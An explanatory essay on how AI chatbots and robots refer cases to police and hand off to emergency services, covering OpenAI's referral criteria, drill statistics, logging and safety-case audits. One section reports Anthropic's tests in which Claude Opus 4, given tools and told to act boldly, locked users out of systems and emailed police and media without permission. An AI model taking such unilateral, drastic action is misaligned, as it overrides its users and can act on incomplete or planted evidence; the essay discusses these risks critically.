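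OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required. She explained that the company had since loosened its criteria, so a referral no longer required the user to mention a target, a method or a time. It had also brought in mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police.

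Canada's AI minister replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out OpenAI's promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI gave more detail in *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026. Trained staff assess what the software flags, investigate a few serious cases further, and notify the police if they find an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

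British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, claiming that one call to the police could have prevented the attack, as Owen (2026) reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. A call might have prevented it, but the attack alone doesn't prove that the old threshold was unreasonable. Judging that would require knowing how many similar accounts the reviewers saw whose owners never hurt anyone. A US judge has ordered the chat logs to be made public on 8 December 2026, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The logs should show what the reviewers could read, but not how many other accounts looked the same.

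The ban did little to reduce the danger because the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name. A robot company that responded to suspected abuse by closing the father's account would make a similar mistake, because it would lose contact with the child.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it gave no figure for earlier quarters and no count of arrests or mistakes. It has promised a public safety report in early 2027. Until it publishes more, outsiders cannot tell whether its looser referral criteria catch more attackers or mainly send police to people who were venting.

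In one known case, OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, and the FBI forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and is now banned from approaching the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies, Rijo reports. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led to the detention of an innocent man. Either way, OpenAI should have sent both sides of the conversation, because a reply can change how a message reads.

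Robot makers shouldn't simply copy OpenAI's "imminent" test. It suits a planned attack, but abuse at home often continues for years without harm ever looking imminent. If a girl mentions that her father hits her when she misspells words, her case might never meet that standard. A standard closer to the "reasonable suspicion" that applies to many mandated reporters would suit it better.

### A model that contacted authorities unasked

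In May 2025, Anthropic described a more drastic form of automatic reporting in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on the model's abilities and risks. In some tests, the researchers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, along with tools such as email and an instruction to act boldly. The model frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of computer systems and emailing the police and the media. In one example, it wrote to American regulators about falsified safety data from a drug trial.

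This model too had no body, and both the wrongdoing and the recipients were part of a test. The findings don't show that ordinary users faced the same risk, because the model had unusually broad access to tools and unusually strong encouragement to use them. Anthropic noted that earlier models had behaved similarly, though less readily, and advised people to be careful with such instructions.

There is a case for letting a model report wrongdoing without permission, because asking first defeats the purpose if whoever is in charge is the wrongdoer, whether a violent father or a dishonest drug company. But Anthropic warned that a model could misfire if its users gave it incomplete or misleading information. A model in a company's email system sees only some of the documents, and somebody can plant false ones. A home robot hears only part of what goes on in a house, and an angry former partner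 could play it a misleading recording.

Base rates make this worse. If a model reads a million harmless conversations for each real crime, most of its reports will be false unless it is almost never wrong.

An operator can keep most of the benefit of automated reporting by letting the model contact only the operator's trained reviewers and the emergency services. The operator should agree in advance with the emergency services and child-protection specialists on what may trigger a direct call, such as a child asking for the police or a person lying unconscious.

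## How can a handoff route be tested and audited?

Even after agreeing with the emergency services on what should trigger a call, an operator may not know whether anyone will answer it at three in the morning. The operator has to measure each step of the route and run drills in bad conditions to find out. Someone outside the company should be able to check the results.

### What to measure

| Step | Measure | How the figure can mislead |
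|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of reserved situations that the machine recognises in time | The machine's own log may not contain the ones it missed |
| Safe state | Seconds from detection to a safe state, and share of stops that block somebody | The quickest place to stop may be in front of a fire engine |
| Notice | Seconds until a person who can act answers | The company may count a recorded greeting as an answer |
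| Decision | Seconds until someone entitled to decide has decided | A remote assistant's guess looks like a fast decision |
| Resumption | Share of restarts without a release, and delay after a release | A machine that never restarts has no wrongful restarts |
| Record | Share of handoffs that an outsider can reconstruct | The company may choose which handoffs to show |
| Referrals, where relevant | Numbers of false and missed referrals | Agencies' findings don't show reliably which referrals were false |

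A company should report its longest wait on emergency calls and the share of calls that missed the time limit, as well as the average and median, which can hide the worst cases. Suppose it answers nine calls in five seconds each and the tenth, from a fire crew, after eight minutes. The average wait is about 52 seconds and the median is five.

A route can fail fairly often even if every step seems reliable. If each of the six steps works 98% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole route works only about 89% of the time. Operators should also count complete handoffs, from the first sight of the tape to the release.

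California used to require companies testing automated cars to report every time automated driving was switched off, even when a test driver was only being cautious. The California DMV concluded that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and now asks only about takeovers in response to a system failure. This removes a reason for companies to discourage test drivers from taking over as a precaution. But the new reports may leave out cases where a driver takes over because the car hasn't recognised a police cordon, if nothing in the car has malfunctioned.

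### Counting what the machine missed

Missed referrals are harder to detect than false ones, which leave evidence because a reviewer or an agency has to deal with them. When the machine misses a case, it does nothing, so there is no evidence and nobody outside knows there was anything to report. A company that counts only the alerts it sent could miss half the real cases without noticing.

The fire service's records can help estimate how many street closures a fleet missed. Suppose the fleet logged 180 real closures in a month, the fire service recorded 150 on the streets where the cars were driving, and 135 appear on both lists. The cars caught 90% of the closures that the fire service knew about. If they caught the same share of the rest, there were about 200 closures in total and the cars missed about 20, including five that are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if cars and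 dispatchers tend to overlook the same closures, such as one officer blocking a lane for five minutes.

Child abuse is much harder to count. Agencies, hospitals and courts discover some cases later. A researcher bound by confidentiality could compare those cases with a list of robot owners and give the company only the totals. This might take years, and it would still leave out abuse that nobody discovers.

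Listening to recordings that the software didn't flag isn't a good substitute. In the earlier example of 100,000 homes, the robots missed harm in 200, or about one in 470 of the homes that produced no referral. If reviewers listened to a year of recordings from 1,000 homes without a referral, they could expect to find about two missed cases and would intrude on about 998 other families.

Planted test cases avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer. Airports use them to check security staff. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. Undercover testers also carry mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints, and ABC News reported in 2015 that American screeners had missed them in 67 of 70 tests.

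A robot company could test a handoff route by renting a flat and having adult actors read scripts written by child-protection specialists. The scripts should include partial disclosures and retractions, and a television should be on in the background. Reviewers shouldn't know which alerts are tests, but someone else has to stop the test alerts before they reach an agency. A robot that catches 95 of 100 scripted disclosures may catch a smaller share from real children who mumble.

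Tests should also look like ordinary use. American regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An auditor should therefore test machines taken from the working fleet, without telling the company when.

### What a log must hold

To reconstruct a handoff, an outsider needs:

- sensor data from shortly before the machine detected the situation until its release, including signs that the software dismissed;
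- the versions of the software, the map and the list of reserved decisions in use at the time;
- the message as the machine or company sent it, with the times of sending and delivery;
- the name and role of whoever answered, and the pictures or data they had in front of them;
- the order in the authority's own words, who gave it, and how the company checked their identity;
- what the machine did next, measured at its motors and brakes and not just copied from its plan.

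The clocks have to agree, because if a car's clock runs 40 seconds slow, its log may show the car stopping before the officer signalled. The log should also reveal tampering. Each entry can carry a checksum calculated from that entry and the previous checksum, so changing one entry breaks the match with every later checksum. The company could still rewrite the whole log and recalculate the checksums, unless it gives the latest checksum to an outsider every day.

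A log may also omit the events an auditor is looking for. Qin and colleagues audited 240,000 decision logs from simulations of their robot control layer and competing systems, and found that no action under their layer had skipped the required checks. But an action that bypassed the layer might not appear in its log. A separate record from the motor controllers would help auditors find such actions. Even if no action skipped the checks, that wouldn't show that the checks reached the right decisions. In the trials, the layer also detected only 61.3% of violations that arose while an action was under way.

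### California's data rules and the AI Act

The California DMV requires a separate recorder that stores sensor data in read-only form, but the state's rule on keeping 30 seconds of that data for three years applies only to collisions. If a car drives through a police cordon without hitting anything, the rule doesn't require the company to keep any data. After a police notice, the DMV can ask for audio and video of the whole traffic stop, but the regulation on notices doesn't expressly require the company to record them.

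The AI Act's logging duties are broader but less precise. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how it works in use. Providers and deployers must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act leaves the manufacturer to work out which events to record. A robot might therefore make a useful record of passing a cordon only if its designers had anticipated cordons. Like the Act's reporting duty, the logging duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and hardly apply to cars.

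Data kept for only six months would be gone by the time a complaint reached court a year later. An operator could instead treat every handoff as California treats a collision, saving the data from 30 seconds before detection until the release and keeping them for three years.

### Logs in the home

In a home, a log this complete would amount to surveillance. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that contractors had shared on social media pictures taken by test versions of a robot vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government claims that it had kept children's voice recordings too long and had not deleted them when parents asked.

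A home robot can hold the last minute of sound on the device and overwrite it unless the software flags a remark. Only the flagged clip then goes to the company, which should record everyone who opens it. This protects the family's privacy, but if the software misses a disclosure, the recording is erased and nobody can count the miss. That loss is probably acceptable, because the company can use planted test cases to estimate how often its robots miss disclosures.

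Parents in the United States have a legal right to have a young child's data deleted, and a father under suspicion has a reason to use that right. Before selling the robot, the company should get legal advice on when it may keep a flagged clip despite a deletion request.

### What 300 successful drills show

If a route fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent drills in a row is

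(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 drills would be about 4.9%. A company that sees no failures in 300 drills can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of drills gives a quick estimate of this limit, but only when there have been no failures.

| Drills | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
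|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | About 10% |
| 300 | 0 | About 1% |
| 300 | 1 | About 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | About 0.1% |

After one failure, the company can report the higher limit, or fix the fault and start counting again. It can't throw out the failed drill and count only the other 299. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high for a large fleet. At the rough estimate of five handoffs a day in California, one would fail every 20 days on average.

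The drills also have to be independent. If a company runs ten drills at each of 30 junctions, and success depends almost entirely on the junction, it learns little more than it would from 30 drills. The upper limit is then closer to 10% than 1%.

The result covers only conditions like those in the drills. Three hundred passes on dry afternoons don't support the 1% limit for rainy nights, when wet tape reflects headlights and fewer staff are on duty. To support the limit separately in five kinds of conditions, the company would need 1,500 drills, 300 for each. Simulation can supply many of them cheaply, but it won't reveal errors such as the night shift having the wrong telephone number.

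### Overload and lost connections

Most drills involve one car and one caller, with staff ready for the call. Suppose two people answer a company's emergency line and calls average five minutes. If two calls an hour arrive at random times, a standard queueing formula predicts that about 1% of callers will wait more than 30 seconds. If a citywide power cut raises the rate to 18 calls an hour, the formula predicts that about 61% will wait that long. The company could do well in ordinary drills and still break California's 30-second limit on most calls during the power cut.

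An overload drill should send many test calls and requests from cars at once, to match what happened during the San Francisco power cut. The company needs extra staff on standby so the drill doesn't delay a real firefighter.

Drills must also include lost connections, because an instruction to leave an area can't reach a car that is offline. A company's permit application must describe its backups and what the car can do if its communication link fails. Its safety case must also give the average and maximum delays between car and remote assistant and explain how the company tested that the system can cope with them, but neither description shows what happens in a real incident.

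On a closed site, testers can disconnect a car, send the emergency message and then put a cordon in front of the car. They should record how soon staff notice that the car hasn't acknowledged the message, and whether the car stops by itself. When the car reconnects, it should receive the current restrictions, not an old copy. Some drills should combine lost connections with overload, since a power cut can cause both.

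California's description of a safety case includes how the company tests its incident response plans, such as through simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises. It doesn't set a minimum number of tests or a pass mark. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imagined emergency. This can reveal confusion about who decides, but it doesn't test whether anyone answers the phone.

### The safety case

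Since April 2026, companies applying for a California permit have had to describe their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the automated system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover ordinary faults, dangers that arise when nothing is broken, AI safety, cybersecurity and daily operations. For driverless cars, it must also cover what prompts a request for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond and how the cars interact with emergency crews.

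For instance, a company might claim that its cars leave an emergency zone promptly. It could argue that messages reach its staff, that staff direct the cars in time and that the cars can find a way out. The evidence for the first two points might be 300 drills. A good reviewer would notice that all of them were held on quiet weekdays, so the company is assuming that its staff are never overloaded.

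The California DMV first checks that the application is complete, then reviews its substance, and can choose to consult outside experts. It decided against prescribing one standard because no single standard covers all of automated driving. It asks for a description of the safety case rather than all the evidence, which it thought could be too technical and voluminous. A reviewer who reads only the description can check the reasoning but not the data behind it. The DMV could pick a few important claims and ask for the raw evidence supporting them.

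A safety case can also go out of date. For driverless testing, a company must submit a new description if it wants to enter new areas, run at different hours or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. A new software version is not on the California DMV's lists of changes that require such a submission. Fire chiefs may also have trouble checking the safety case, because companies can redact confidential business information from the copy the public can request.

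A worse problem is that a company may write a safety case to prove its system is safe, not to find out whether it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the document was full of errors and had missed the dangers behind the accident. The people responsible had tended to assume the aircraft was safe because of its long service record, and an independent adviser had approved their work without checking it properly.

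### Who checks the operator?

| Who checks | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator itself | Nearly everything | It has reasons to overlook its own failures |
| A regulator | What it knows to ask for | It may have few specialists, and companies fear penalties |
| A third-party auditor | What the contract allows | The company usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| UK no-blame inspectors | Evidence they can compel people to provide | They can't order changes |

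Self-reporting costs little and can cover every incident, but the Cruise disclosures showed how much a company can leave out. A narrow definition can also exclude incidents. Companies testing driverless cars in California must report each month on cars immobilised in a traffic lane, including how long each stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The California DMV counts a car as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a fire engine for five minutes, then drives on by itself after getting an answer from a remote assistant, may therefore not count. Many of the cars that stalled during the power cut might not have counted either.

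A regulator can seek information beyond what companies report. The DMV, for example, can ask a company for details of an incident after a credible report from the public or on a public website, and can suspend the company if it doesn't respond.

A third-party auditor can bring skills that a small regulator lacks. To limit conflicts of interest, the regulator could choose the auditor and the company could pay a fixed fee regardless of the result. The auditor should also be free to pick which incidents to examine.

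Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame or liability. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that they will work much like the country's air, marine and rail accident investigators. They will be able to examine collisions and near misses, whether or not the automated vehicle was at fault, and to require access to evidence and premises if people won't cooperate. They will publish their findings and make non-binding recommendations.

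A separate enforcement body will be able to fine a company or suspend a vehicle's authorisation. The Department for Transport plans to stop this body from obtaining the inspectors' evidence, but the inspectors may reuse data the enforcement body has already collected, so the company doesn't have to answer the same request twice.

The case for the firewall is that a remote assistant is more likely to admit guessing if the admission won't lead to the company losing its authorisation. The objection is that the public may have to wait while enforcers look for a danger that inspectors already know about. Inspectors should therefore be able to publish an urgent warning during an investigation, and the department is considering such a power.

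The inspectors don't seem to have started work. Almost all of the Act's provisions depend on further regulations, according to SHMA's *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* (2026), and the government was still collecting views on the framework until March 2026. The minister responsible opened a consultation on the safety principles in June, to run until September (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The government has been aiming to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

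### Auditing one emergency message

In an invented example, a warehouse catches fire on Cedar Street, Oakland. At 21:10 a dispatcher sends a robotaxi company a message to keep its cars out of the area for two hours. The company reports that it received the message at 21:10:50 and directed its fleet to leave at 21:12:40, ten seconds within the two-minute limit.

Three weeks later an auditor picks this incident from the fire service's list, so the company can't offer its best example. For each step, the auditor asks for the company's evidence and compares it with a record the company doesn't control.

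| Step | Evidence from the company | Independent record |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The original message, its delivery record, the identity check and the zone as drawn on the fleet's map | The dispatcher's copy and sending time |
| Safe state | The position of every car in or near the zone, second by second | Traffic cameras and video from fire engines |
| Notice | The direction sent to each car, each car's acknowledgement, and recordings of emergency calls | The dispatch centre's call log |
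| Decision | Who set the area and duration, and any later changes | The fire commander's log |
| Resumption | Who lifted the restriction, on whose authority, and which car entered first | The time the fire service reopened the street |
| Record | Software versions, clock checks and a list of everyone who opened or changed the log | The checksum held outside the company |

According to the delivery record, the message reached the company's inbox at 21:10:05. The company started timing 45 seconds later, when an employee opened the message. The direction took 2 minutes 35 seconds from delivery, so it was late. The auditor should use the delivery time, because otherwise a company could meet any deadline by leaving messages unread.

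Twelve cars were inside the zone. Eleven acknowledged the direction within seconds, but the twelfth had lost its connection and stood next to a fire hydrant until 21:19. The company had issued its direction to the whole fleet, so this car didn't cause a separate breach of the two-minute rule. But the company's staff could see that one acknowledgement was missing, and according to the call log, nobody told the fire service.

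The commander's log also shows that the dispatcher extended the restriction by an hour at 23:02. The message went to an employee whose shift had ended at 23:00, so the zone expired on the company's map at 23:10 and two cars drove in four minutes later. The company's report didn't mention them because its software had recorded an ordinary expiry, but the auditor counts them as two wrongful resumptions.

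The company can send all emergency messages to a shared inbox with an alarm, time responses from delivery and alert a supervisor when a car doesn't acknowledge a direction. The auditor then arranges an unannounced drill with the dispatch centre at a shift change, with one car offline and the emergency line busy. The drill includes a forged message to test the identity check. If the company passes, it needs 299 more passes to support a failure rate below 1% in those conditions.
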